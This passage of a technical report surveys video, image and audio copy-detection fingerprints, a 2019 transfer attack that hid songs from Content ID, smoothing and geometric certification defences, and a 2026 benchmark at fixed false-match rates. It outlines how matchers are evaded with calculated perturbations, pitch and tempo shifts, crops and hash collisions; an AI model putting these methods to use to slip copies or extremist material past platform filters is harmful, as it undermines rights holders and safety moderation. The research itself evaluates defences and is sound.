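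### From contest scores to a platform

The contest gives good evidence that learned descriptors can recognise many combinations of the listed alterations. It gives weaker evidence about unfamiliar edits, because the teams knew most of the listed alterations and trained on similar edits. Wang and colleagues at Friendship First even fine-tuned their networks on the contest's own labelled copies, because the edits they had generated looked different from those in the queries.

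WeChat's descriptor score fell from 91.8% on the validation queries to 87.2% on the final test, and Friendship First's fell from 92.0% to 85.1%. The final test introduced blur and screenshots, and these unfamiliar alterations may explain part of the drop. WeChat's team blamed it on having combined only four models. The organisers chose alterations that resembled ordinary and evasive editing, and did not compute any to fool a particular network, as an attacker might.

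Micro-average precision is also not measured at a fixed false-match rate. Suppose a system finds 2,000 of the true pairs at a threshold where 90% of its matches are correct. It also makes about 222 false matches in 323 million comparisons, or 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ per comparison. In the contest, that is about three false matches per hundred queries. Against a library of ten million references, the same rate would produce about seven false matches per upload.

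Precision would also fall if copies were rarer. If 1% of queries contained copied material instead of 23%, the same system would find about 87 true pairs and still make more than 200 false matches, so fewer than a third of its matches would be correct. Kazempourradi and colleagues criticise copy-detection benchmarks for ranking descriptors by average precision, and instead compare descriptors at fixed false-match rates.

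### Better accuracy and lower cost since 2023

Several later systems reduce the storage and computing time needed for matching. Fojcik and Syga's method chooses frames based on scene changes instead of taking one every second. On a subset of the contest's training videos, this made the descriptors 56% smaller and doubled the processing speed, while lowering the score only from 93.4% to 92.6%. Playing the queries 1.5 times as fast cut WeChat's score to 87.1% but didn't change the new method's score, because it still picked the same frames. The new method also withstood tampering with individual frames much better than WeChat's did.

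Fojcik went much further in 2026 by replacing the usual neural network with logical operations such as AND and OR. The most compact version stores a 30-second clip in a quarter of a kilobyte and processes more than 11,000 clips a second. ViSiL, an older neural network in the same comparison, needs about two megabytes per clip and processes 6.5 clips a second. But Fojcik tested the method only on film trailers with six kinds of distortion, not on the contest's harder videos.

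Lu, Nie and colleagues (2026) improve the training for still images in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*. Their program records where each pixel goes as it edits a picture, so the network learns which patches of the copy correspond to which patches of the original, rather than only that the two pictures match. At a threshold where 90% of matches are correct, their descriptor finds 68% of copies, and a slower network that examines both pictures together finds 84%. A platform could not run the slower network on every pair, but it could use descriptors to choose a few candidates and run the slower network on those.

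TikTok uses a model that compares pairs of videos in this way. In *MatchLM2Lite*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on pictures, sound and text together, then trained a small one to imitate it. The small model does 35 times less computation and keeps about three quarters of the large model's improvement over TikTok's previous system. In a live test, it reduced views of reproduced videos by 2.5%.

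TikTok's model has a different task from the contest's matchers, though. People labelled its training videos by judging whether each added enough original value to existing material, under company rules that TikTok keeps mostly secret. Two videos can share a recording without breaking those rules, so the model's errors include results that differ from people's judgements of originality, as well as failures to recognise a copy.

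## A 2019 attack on Content ID and what robustness research offers

*Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) describes how three University of Maryland researchers built their own music fingerprinter and used it to calculate changes to two songs. YouTube's Content ID no longer recognised either song. The organisers of Meta's later contest did not compute any alterations to fool a particular matcher.

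Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. The Maryland team said it wanted to raise awareness of the threat and that it had notified the affected companies before publishing.

### A substitute for a secret matcher

YouTube keeps Content ID's workings secret, so nobody outside the company can calculate directly which changes would defeat it. Saadatpanah and colleagues therefore used a transfer attack, in which they built the attack on a substitute model, a simple version of Shazam's peak-based method, and then tried it on the real system.

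The researchers wrote the substitute as a small neural network whose layers smooth the sound, compute the spectrogram and mark the peaks. The layers do fixed arithmetic, so the network needed no training. This form lets a program compute gradients, which show how a slight change to each moment of the sound would affect the overlap between the altered song's fingerprint and the original's. The program repeatedly adjusts the sound to reduce the overlap, within a fixed limit on the size of the changes that keeps the song recognisable.

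The team first ran a white-box attack on the substitute itself, meaning that they knew the model and could compute its gradients. Changes of at most 1.2% of the signal's full range removed 90% of the song's hashes, and changes of 3.8% removed 99%. According to the team, listeners would not notice either change. The attacks on real services needed larger changes, because a tiny shift in a peak can break an exact lookup in one matcher and make no difference to another.

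The table gives the size of the changes needed to fool each service. Each figure is the largest change at any point in the signal, as a share of the signal's full range.

| Service | Calculated change | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| AudioTag | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Content ID | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Random noise had to be four times as large as the calculated change to fool AudioTag, a free service that identifies songs, and about three times as large to fool Content ID. The changes that fooled AudioTag were hard to hear. Those that fooled Content ID were "quite noticeable", though a listener would still recognise the songs immediately.

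Both services identified the unaltered clips, so the songs were in their libraries and the changes caused the misses. But the test used only 30 seconds each of "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" by Stevie Wonder and "Tik Tok" by Kesha. In the version they presented at a conference in 2020, Saadatpanah and colleagues replaced the two songs with Billboard hits from the previous ten years. Changes of the same size hid 90% of the songs from AudioTag and 67% from Content ID. They don't give the number of songs, but 67% is a more useful figure than two successes out of two, because an attack that works on 67% of songs would succeed on both of two randomly chosen songs about 45% of the time.

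Random noise is also a weak baseline, because peak-based fingerprints tolerate noise unusually well. In 2009 Smitelli found that Content ID withstood heavy background noise but failed when he changed the pitch or tempo by 5% or less. The comparison shows that a calculated change does more damage than noise of the same size, but the team did not test whether it also does more damage than ordinary editing.

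The more surprising result is that the attack transferred at all, since the Maryland researchers were not experts in audio and called their substitute model rudimentary. Because AudioTag was so easy to fool, they suspected that it used a similar design. Content ID was harder to fool, probably because it differed more from the substitute, though a looser match threshold could also explain this.

Since the 2019 attack, researchers have studied attacks on music systems less than attacks on image or speech systems. *MAIA* (2025) presents an attack on programs that classify music by genre or recognise cover songs, and still calls the field "comparatively underexplored".

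### Are matchers unusually exposed?

Saadatpanah and colleagues argue that copyright matchers are easier to attack than many other systems, mainly because most uploads match nothing in the library. An app that names songs can return its best guess even when the evidence is weak, because its user is presumably playing a known song. A copyright matcher that did the same would flag innocent uploads, so it has to require strong evidence. An attacker therefore only needs to weaken the evidence a little to avoid a match.

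In the invented bell-curve example from the start of this report, altered copies score 60 on average and unrelated recordings score 20, with a standard deviation of 5. Among ten million unrelated songs, the highest score is typically about 46. To fool an app that always returns its best guess, an attacker would have to push a typical copy below 46, a drop of about 14 points. Escaping a copyright matcher with a threshold of 50 takes a drop of just over 10 points, or just over 5 if the platform raises the threshold to 55 to avoid false matches.

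The argument is sound, but its contrast with song-naming apps is overstated. Shazam also uses a match threshold, though a platform with millions of uploads needs a much stricter one.

The team gives two further reasons. A platform's library contains many works with similar features, so a small change to a song can change the matching decision. An uploader also sends the altered file directly to the platform, which is easier than fooling a car's camera with a doctored stop sign, since the sign must work from different distances and in different light.

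### Rotations and shifts

The Maryland attack made many small changes to a signal, whereas mirroring, cropping or rotating a picture moves everything in it at once. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied how well image classifiers sort pictures into categories when the pictures are rotated or shifted, in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*.

They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture in each direction. They tested every picture in all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted the classifier as correct only if it got all of them right. They used three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand categories).

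| Share of pictures classified correctly | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| Worst alteration found with gradients | 80% | 63% | 63% |
| Worst of ten random alterations | 73% | 20% | 48% |
| Worst of all 775 | 26% | 3% | 31% |

Ten random combinations of rotation and shift fooled the classifier more often than 200 steps of a gradient method. A gradient method makes small changes that each make an error slightly more likely, but the angles that fool a classifier are scattered. The classifier might misidentify an image at 7° and 19° but not in between, so the method often gets stuck. Search works well because a rotation with a shift has only three settings. It also needs only the classifier's answers, not knowledge of how the classifier works.

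Training classifiers to withstand small changes to each pixel did not reliably help. On MNIST, such a classifier was right on only 1% of pictures in the full search, compared with 26% for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 it was right on 6%, compared with 3% for an ordinary one, but it was less accurate on unaltered pictures.

A small shift shows why this protection doesn't carry over. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Shifting it by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The two rows look nearly the same to a person, but two pixels have changed by the full range, so measured by pixel differences the change is large. Training a classifier to ignore changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel doesn't teach it to ignore this shift.

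These results don't directly measure how many copies a matcher would miss, because a classifier has to choose among categories, whereas a matcher can compare an upload with the original and test several rotations of it. Newer networks may also do better. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that larger ones tended to withstand geometric changes better. Their program can find an alteration close to the most damaging one for a picture in a few seconds.

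### Training on the worst alterations

SSCD, the network behind Meta's baseline, learns from random alterations. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether it helps to train an image classifier on the hardest alterations instead. For each training picture, they made ten randomly rotated and shifted copies and trained the classifier on the one it handled worst. This made training about six times slower.

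They also tried voting, in which the classifier labels several randomly rotated and shifted versions of a picture and returns the most common label. The table shows the results of the full search against each defence.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 3% | 31% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 96% | 59% | 33% |
| Worst of ten | 97% | 69% | 53% |
| Best combination of worst-of-ten training and voting | 98% | 82% | 56% |

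On ImageNet, training on random alterations barely helped and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76% to 66%. Worst-of-ten training raised accuracy on altered pictures to 53% and left accuracy on unaltered ones at 76%. A designer could train a copy detector the same way, using the altered version that scores lowest against its original. As in SSCD, the training would still need to push different images apart.

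Training of this kind protects only against the alterations it covers. *DINOHash* (2025), by Singhi, Gupta and Struppek, presents a perceptual hash trained on adversarial examples. In *Double Down on Defense* (2026), Sun, Kim and colleagues attacked this hash with full knowledge of how it works, and it missed every altered copy. Even their smallest attacks allowed an average change of about 4.5% of the brightness range, which may be more than the training covered.

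The same attack defeated SSCD every time, even though SSCD missed only 0.5% of copies after mild, ordinary edits such as compression and cropping. A fingerprint can therefore recognise everyday copies very well and still fail completely against an attacker who can compute its gradients.

### Combining unlike fingerprints

A platform can also use two fingerprints that work in different ways and flag a copy if either matches. An attack calculated to defeat one may not defeat the other. In a test by Kazempourradi and colleagues, changes that always defeated a learned audio fingerprint never stopped Chromaprint from matching the songs.

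The benefit looks large with invented numbers. At a threshold of 50, the fingerprint in the earlier bell-curve example misses 16% of altered copies. Suppose a platform adds a second, equally accurate fingerprint whose errors are independent of the first's. Two fingerprints can produce twice as many false matches, so the platform raises both thresholds to about 50.6 to compensate. Each then misses about 17% of altered copies, but both miss the same copy only 3% of the time.

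Real errors are not independent, because one edit can disrupt several fingerprints at once. Changing the pitch, for example, moves the peaks that Shazam's method uses and also disrupts Chromaprint. In the worst case, both fingerprints miss exactly the same copies, so the second one requires extra computation and a stricter threshold without helping the platform catch more copies. Two fingerprints help most when they depend on different parts of a video, such as the picture and the sound.

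Requiring both fingerprints to match makes false matches rarer, but an attacker then needs to defeat only one of them.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Training and combining fingerprints can make attacks harder, but neither proves that an attack will fail. Randomised smoothing can provide such a proof for small changes. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier or matcher on each, and takes the majority answer.

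An attacker's small change does little to the vote because the noise is much larger. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every pixel value, and the noisy versions match with probability p. If an attacker changes the picture by a total distance δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the new probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The majority still matches as long as this is above one half, which holds whenever δ is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, if σ is 0.1 and 97.7% of noisy versions match, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 0.2. R is called the certified radius. No change smaller than R can turn the match into a miss, however cleverly the attacker chooses it.

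Sun and colleagues applied this to eight image hashes without retraining them. Their system, DualShield, adds noise to both the reference and the upload and compares 5,100 noisy pairs. It uses 100 pairs to choose an answer and the other 5,000 to calculate the radius. DualShield also slightly alters each reference picture before its owner publishes it, so copies of the published version are harder to disguise.

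| Defence | White-box attacks that succeed | Attacks without access to gradients that succeed | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% | – |
| Smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.25 |
| Smoothing and altered references | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.30 |

Much of the improvement comes from the altered references, which limits DualShield's usefulness for copyright and safety matching. A studio can't change copies of a film already in circulation, and nobody can alter a terrorist's original video before its release. With some hashes, the changes can also be visible.

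The certified radius is also tiny. The pictures have 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, on a scale from 0 to 1. A total change of 0.3, spread evenly over all those values, moves each one by less than a tenth of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Rounding a picture's exact values to those levels typically changes it by about 1.0 in total, more than three times the radius, so the guarantee doesn't even cover rounding. In practice, though, DualShield resisted much larger changes. At the smallest attack size, 40, fewer than one white-box attack in a thousand succeeded.

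The number of noisy comparisons largely determines the radius. If all 5,000 noisy pairs match, we can be 99.9% confident that p, the probability that a noisy pair matches, is at least 99.86%, which gives a radius of 0.299. For most of the eight hashes, the average radius reached this maximum. Using 50,000 pairs would raise the maximum only to about 0.36.

Protecting SSCD against calculated changes with DualShield also raised its miss rate after mild ordinary edits from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of cropping and rotation. That would be a bad trade-off for a platform whose uploaders crop films far more often than they calculate changes to evade matching.

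*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains hashes so that a program can prove limits on the effect of small pixel changes. One of these hashes, C-PDQ, had no misses after ordinary edits, and no attack succeeded against it under DualShield. These results are among the best-looking, but they are meaningless for matching because C-PDQ also matched every unrelated pair in the test, with or without DualShield. At that threshold, it would flag every upload as a copy.

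### Certificates for rotation and scaling

The radius in DualShield covers small changes to pixel values. Even a slight geometric change can fall far outside it, as the shifted row of pixels showed. Other researchers have developed certificates for geometric changes.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, a system that computes bounds that cover every rotation of a picture within a given range. There are infinitely many angles between 0° and 45°, so they can't all be tested one by one. Instead, DeepG finds two straight lines for each pixel, one that stays below the pixel's brightness at every angle and one that stays above it.

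In one example, DeepG calculates a pixel's brightness at five angles and fits the line 1.07 − 0.9φ below those five values, where φ is the angle in radians. The brightness might dip below the line between those angles, so DeepG proves that it dips by at most 0.10 and lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is never above the brightness at any angle in the range. A verifier then tracks the limits for all the pixels through the network. If the correct category scores highest for every image within those limits, the classifier is right at every angle in the range.

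The proof can fail even if the classifier is right at every angle, because the limits also allow combinations of pixel values that no rotation produces.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) combines this kind of reasoning with random noise. For rotation, it tests many closely spaced angles and proves that every angle in between gives nearly the same picture as a tested one. Smoothing then covers the small remaining difference. On CIFAR-10, TSS certified 64% of pictures for all rotations of up to 30° in either direction, compared with 11% for DeepG. However, its certificates hold with 99.9% confidence, while DeepG's are certain.

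TSS also produced the first substantial certificates of this kind for ImageNet, but at a considerable cost in accuracy.

| ImageNet test | Correct, unaltered | Correct under the strongest attack tried | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 30°, ordinary classifier | 74.4% | 37.0% | – |
| Rotation up to 30°, TSS | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% |
| Scaling up to 30%, ordinary classifier | 74.4% | 49.8% | – |
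| Scaling up to 30%, TSS | 50.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% |

The certified classifier was hardly better than the ordinary one against the rotation attacks Li and colleagues tried, and clearly worse against their scaling attacks. It had a guarantee, but it made far more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

Certification has since become faster. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a verifier at least 60 times as fast as earlier ones, which made it possible to use certificates during training. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) improved on the speed and precision of DeepG's method for rotation, scaling, shearing (skewing) and translation. Both papers still deal with neural networks that process one picture at a time.

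### Would a certificate cover a search through a library?

DeepG and TSS prove that a classifier gives a picture the same label under every alteration within a given range. A copy detector would need a different guarantee, for example that a reference image rotated by any angle up to 10° still scores above the match threshold when compared with the original. DualShield is closer to this, because its certificate concerns a match between one reference and one upload.

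A platform already has the references, so it could compute their certificates for rotation in advance. TSS took between 200 and 2,000 seconds per ImageNet picture on a machine with one graphics processor. At that speed, ten million pictures would take one machine 63 to 630 years, or a thousand machines three weeks to eight months. A large company could afford this for pictures, but video would cost much more because it has many frames.

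A certificate for a pair is useful only if the matcher compares that pair. DualShield would need 51 billion noisy comparisons to check one upload against ten million references. A practical system would first use a quick search to choose perhaps a hundred candidates, which reduces the number to 510,000. But the certificate doesn't cover the quick search. If an attacker's change keeps the right reference off the candidate list, the system never compares the upload with it.

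A platform could close this gap by proving that the quick search also finds every copy within the certified range. None of these certificates proves that. They also don't cover edits outside their range, so a proof for rotation doesn't apply to a copy with a caption and a border.

Certificates against missed copies do not limit false matches either. Sun and colleagues checked only 2,000 unrelated pairs for each hash, far too few to measure the rates that a large library requires. Attackers can also create false matches. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026) reports different pictures with identical fingerprints under Apple's NeuralHash. For Microsoft's PhotoDNA, it reports pairs with nearly identical fingerprints, found after between about 25,000 and 131,000 evaluations.

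### When a system tolerates too much

A system can also ignore changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a classifier trained to ignore changes of that size still labels it a 3.

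Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used a classifier proven to label 87% of the test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that limit so that people would read them differently, and asked 40 people to label them. The classifier agreed with the people on 63% of 100 digits altered by a program, and on only 12% of 50 altered by hand.

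The proof was correct, but it assumed that a change of 0.4 per pixel never turns one digit into another. When such a change did produce a different digit, the proof guaranteed the wrong answer.

Stronger protection made this problem worse. On images the program successfully altered within the 0.4 limit, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 51% of the time, while five protected ones agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped because it taught the classifier about changes that don't matter, but the classifiers trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than an unprotected one.

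Excessive invariance causes false matches in a copy detector. Suppose a shop's catalogue contains two photographs of the same shirt that differ only in a small logo. A matcher certified to ignore every change up to the size of that logo would be certain to match the two photographs. A larger certified range may include more distinct works.

### When no threshold can work

The limit behind this trade-off depends on two distances from a reference's fingerprint. Let a be the distance to the fingerprint of the most heavily altered copy that the platform wants to catch, and let d be the distance to that of the closest different work. The matcher reports a match whenever the distance is at most t. It catches the altered copy only if t is at least a, and it avoids matching the different work only if t is less than d. A single threshold can do both only if a is less than d.

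In an invented example, a song has three peaks, at 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 Hz. The first measure adds up how far the three peaks have moved. The second divides each of the two higher peaks by the lowest, which gives ratios of 1.5 and 2 for the original, and adds up the changes in those ratios.

| Upload | Peaks (Hz) | Distance in Hz | Distance in ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, 5% higher | 1,050, 1,575, 2,100 | 225 | 0 |
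| Different song A | 1,000, 1,480, 2,050 | 70 | 0.07 |
| Different song B | 1,300, 1,950, 2,600 | 1,350 | 0 |

If the library's only other work is song A, then a is 225 and d is 70 when the matcher measures in Hz. Catching the copy takes a threshold of at least 225, but any threshold of 70 or more also matches song A, so no threshold works. When the matcher measures ratios instead, a is 0 and d is 0.07, so a threshold of 0.03 catches the copy without matching song A.

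The new measure changes both distances, which is why a better fingerprint can succeed where a different threshold can't. But it can also hide a difference that matters. Song B was easy to tell from the original in Hz because its pitch is much higher, but it has the same ratios, so its distance is now 0.

The designer can add back some of the discarded information, for instance by also requiring the lowest peaks to be within 10% of each other. The copy at 1,050 Hz passes this test, but song B at 1,300 Hz fails, as would a copy raised by 20%. Six and Leman did something similar in Panako by storing the rough position of two peaks in each hash.

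Tolerant matching works better for mirrored pictures. When a matcher tries all eight flips and turns, a mirrored copy's PDQ distance (a) falls from about 127 bits to almost zero, while the average distance between unrelated pictures (d) falls only from 128 to about 116.

In a real library, d depends on the closest different work, which may be much closer than the average one. Adding references can reduce d but never increase it. A fingerprint that separates an altered film from everything else in a small test may therefore fail to do so among ten million references.

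The condition becomes stricter if people also alter the different works. Suppose an edit can move any fingerprint by up to a. A lawful upload of a different work that started at distance d from the reference could then end up at d − a. To guarantee that the matcher catches every copy and spares every such upload, the threshold t must be at least a and less than d − a, so d must be more than 2a. With a at 20 bits and d at 60, a threshold of 30 works. If a rises to 35, no threshold can guarantee both, because an altered copy can be 35 bits from the reference while an altered version of the other work can be only 25 bits away.

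Tramèr and colleagues prove that designers can't expect to find a measure that always places things that should match closer together than things that shouldn't. Anyone who had such a measure for digits could correctly label any new digit by finding the closest labelled example, so finding the measure is as hard as recognising digits perfectly. Similarly, a measure that always placed altered copies of a work closer to it than different works would already solve the problem of recognising copies.

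## An open benchmark of October 2026: evasion at fixed false-match rates

When no threshold separates every altered copy from every different work, a platform has to set a limit on the rate of false matches and accept whatever share of altered copies it can still detect. In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues measured that share for 35 fingerprinting methods with publicly available software. They did not test Content ID, whose software is not public.

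All three authors work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops software for tracing where pictures and recordings come from. The company developed none of the methods tested. The authors used Anthropic's Claude to write much of the code and draft the paper, and they published the code and results so that others can check them.

The benchmark was meant to help recover lost provenance records. A provenance record is a signed statement, stored in a file, of where the file came from and how people have edited it. Uploading a picture or taking a screenshot of it can remove the record, so C2PA, a coalition that sets a standard for these records, specifies how a service can find the record again from a fingerprint of the picture or an invisible watermark. The matching works the same way as it does for copyright, but a false match gives a picture the wrong history instead of the wrong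 copyright claim.

### Thresholds set on items that should not match

| | Methods | Kinds of alteration | Items in the library | Unregistered items used to set thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 21 | 35 | 98,985 | 769 |
| Audio | 6 | 20 | 6,350 | 193 |
| Video | 8 | 24 | 443 | 20 |

The images were product photographs from Amazon listings. The audio was mostly 30-second clips of music, with some recorded speech, and the video was five-second clips from openly licensed films and standard test footage.

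For the image test, the researchers altered 2,000 registered photographs in 35 ways and added the unaltered originals, which made 72,000 test uploads. They made the same alterations to photographs outside the library, for which any match would be false. They used half of these unregistered photographs to set each method's threshold and the other half to check it. A detection counted only if the method ranked the right original first and the score passed the threshold.

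The main target for images was a false-match rate of 10⁻⁷ per comparison, or about 274 false matches in the comparisons that set the threshold. The audio and video collections were too small to measure such a low rate, so their target was one false match per hundred uploads, or very roughly 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per comparison for audio and 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ for video. The video fingerprints therefore faced a much easier standard than the image fingerprints, and the percentages for the three media are not comparable.

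### Images: crops, rotations and overlays

| Image fingerprint | Size in bits | Right original ranked first | Copies detected at 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOHash | 96 | 76.9% | 23.7% |
| PDQ | 256 | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| PDQ, trying all flips and quarter-turns | 256 | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| DINOv2, larger version | 24,576 | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| SSCD | 16,384 | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| 2021 contest winner | 8,192 | 91.9% | 75.5% |

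DINOv2 is a general-purpose network for describing images and was not trained specifically to find copies. The contest winner is the best descriptor from the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, a contest for still images.

DINOv2 ranked the correct original first for 87% of uploads, but about a quarter of those matches scored below the threshold and so were not reported.

The percentages also depend on the mix of alterations, because each kind counts equally. Nearly every method handled compression, resizing and colour changes almost perfectly, so they would do much better on a platform where most copies are only recompressed.

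PDQ failed mainly on geometric changes. When a crop kept the middle 70% of each side, PDQ never ranked the original first, while the smaller version of DINOv2 did so for 91% of pictures and SSCD for 98%. PDQ also never ranked the original first after a 15° rotation, and trying quarter-turns doesn't help with such an angle.

Trying all flips and quarter-turns raised PDQ's detection rate by 5.1 percentage points. Only two of the 36 versions of each picture, the mirrored one and the quarter-turn, could benefit. They made up 5.6% of the uploads, so the search achieved roughly nine tenths of the possible gain. The researchers reset the threshold for the larger search to keep the false-match rate the same, so the gain already accounts for any detections lost to that change.

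Overlays were difficult for every method. The 2021 winner ranked the original first 58% of the time when a photograph was pasted at half size onto another one. When the photograph was placed inside a screenshot, the best method ranked the original first 18% of the time. PDQ and the other simple hashes found none of either kind. Each method describes the whole picture at once instead of splitting it into regions, a technique that helped two teams in Meta's video contest.

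The image code of the ISCC standard trims uniform borders, which helps it recognise copies after some edits but can hurt after others. It was the only simple hash to recognise pictures with a wide margin added, and it recognised all of them. But many product photographs have white backgrounds, and an almost invisible change to the background can alter what the program trims. Overall, the standard 64-bit version detected 42.7% of copies.

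The trained copy detectors led DINOv2 by less here than on the 2021 contest's pictures. On the contest's pictures, the winner had an average precision of 92%, compared with 44% for the smaller DINOv2. On the product photographs, the figures were 82% and 70%. The contest's organisers altered its pictures with the same software that the winner and SSCD used in training, so results on those pictures exaggerate the detectors' advantage.

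### Music: the recording or the kind of sound?

| Audio fingerprint | Copies detected | Original ranked first, two semitones higher | Original ranked first, simulated re-recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromaprint | 70.4% | 0.6% | 45% |
| audfprint | 66.0% | 7.1% | 85% |
| NMFP | 86.2% | 5.7% | 100% |
| CLAP | 38.6% | 91.0% | 23% |

Audfprint, a program by Dan Ellis, pairs peaks as Shazam does. NMFP is a neural network trained to recognise particular recordings. Its lead may be partly artificial, because the researchers could not rule out that it had trained on some of the test tracks. CLAP is a general-purpose network that describes what a sound is like.

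Changing the pitch moves the spectral details that the first three methods rely on, but it changes CLAP's description of the music much less. Noise affects that description badly, and CLAP ranked the right recording first only 17% of the time when the music was ten times as powerful as the noise. Audfprint still ranked the right recording first 88% of the time when other music was as loud as the song.

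The researchers also searched for the smallest change that broke each match. For Chromaprint and audfprint, the median was a pitch change of a quarter of a semitone, or about 1.5%. That was the smallest step they tried, so the true limit may be lower. Content ID tolerated larger changes in Smitelli's 2009 tests, which used only one song. A 5% tempo change was enough to defeat Chromaprint, and 2% was enough for audfprint.

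The median smallest pitch shift that evaded CLAP was two semitones, even though CLAP ranked the right recording first for 91% of copies shifted by that amount. In the search for the smallest shift, a match also had to score above a strict threshold. CLAP gives high similarity scores to many pairs of different songs, so its threshold has to be high, and the right recording can rank first without reaching it.

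The researchers concluded that a small change evades every audio fingerprint in their study. But they left out Panako, which Six and Leman designed to tolerate speed changes, because its licence makes it unsuitable for a commercial online service. The result therefore doesn't show that a fingerprint must either fail when the pitch changes or be imprecise about which recording it matches.

### Video: crops against speed

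| Video fingerprint | Right original ranked first | Copies detected | False-match rate per upload, on held-out clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| vPDQ | 62.8% | 57.7% | 3.2% |
| TMK+PDQF | 77.8% | 63.1% | 6.6% |
| ISCC video code, 256 bits | 80.1% | 65.2% | 6.8% |
| DINOv2, averaged over the clip | 94.7% | 54.7% | 3.2% |
| SSCD, averaged over the clip | 95.8% | 54.3% | 3.6% |

Only learned descriptors still matched copies after flips, rotations and large crops. When a crop kept half the width and half the height, averaged SSCD ranked the original first 98% of the time and vPDQ never did. In a search for the mildest crop that broke each match, vPDQ, TMK+PDQF and the ISCC codes typically failed even when the crop kept 90% of the width and height.

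Speed had the opposite effect. In a separate test, TMK+PDQF and the longer ISCC code still matched all 30 clips at double speed, because dropping frames leaves the remaining frames unchanged. The learned descriptors typically failed at only a 10% speed-up when the matcher compared them frame by frame and required the timing to agree. TMK+PDQF's success is a little surprising because its longer summary records timing, but a five-second clip may be too short for the change in timing to matter.

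The matcher here did not allow for a copy at another speed, unlike the WeChat team's line-fitting method in Meta's contest. These results therefore don't mean that learned descriptors handle speed changes poorly in general.

Averaging the descriptors over a clip made it easy to rank the right original first but hard to confirm the match. Clips from the same film have similar averages, so the threshold had to be higher, and nearly half of the copies fell below it.

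The thresholds were meant to produce a false match for 1% of uploads, but the rate on the held-out clips was 3.2% to 6.8%. The researchers had set the thresholds on 500 uploads made from only 20 clips, with 25 versions of each, and several of the clips came from the same films. The true rate for some methods could be as high as 17%. The differences between methods in the last two columns are therefore only a rough guide, but the failures on cropped copies are too large to be due to chance.

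### Stricter thresholds and near-copies

Tightening the allowed false-match rate for images from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per comparison lowered SSCD's detection rate only from 71.2% to 69.7%, and that of the smaller DINOv2 from 61.2% to 57.1%. Some short hashes could not meet the stricter target. With the 64-bit ISCC code, so many unrelated pictures had identical fingerprints that even requiring an exact match produced too many false matches.

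Near-copies in the catalogue mattered far more. Sellers reuse photographs and designs, so the same artwork may appear on cases for different phones, or the same ring may appear with a different stone. Before the main test, the researchers compared the unaltered pictures using PDQ, SSCD and DINOv2, and treated a pair as near-copies if any of the three gave it a very high score. Under this rule, they removed 6,015 pictures from the library and 486 from the unregistered set. The table shows detection rates at a false-match rate of 10⁻⁷ under this rule and two looser ones.

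| Image fingerprint | Removed if any of the three agreed | Removed if two agreed | Nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 49.5% | 47.1% | 21.4% |
| DINOv2, larger version | 65.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 51.2% | 21.7% |
| 2021 contest winner | 75.5% | 66.5% | 21.2% |

With nothing removed, the best fingerprint was no better than PDQ. A rough calculation shows why. The threshold is set using half of the unregistered set, which would contain about 1,000 photographs in 36 versions each, and the target would allow roughly 380 false matches. But about 240 of those photographs would have a near-copy, and if every version matched it, there would be more than 8,700 false matches. A threshold high enough to reject nearly all of them also rejects most altered copies.

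Duplicates also lowered the measured detection rate for music. Some recordings appeared in the collection under two track numbers, and Chromaprint's detection rate rose from 36.4% to 70.4% once the researchers dealt with these.

The cleaning rule probably favors the three methods that served as judges. If SSCD gave two different designs a very high score, the rule removed one of them, which prevented a false match by SSCD. When two judges had to agree before a design was removed, SSCD lost 20 percentage points and the 2021 winner, which was not a judge, lost nine. SSCD's larger loss may also reflect real near-copies that it detected and the other two judges missed.

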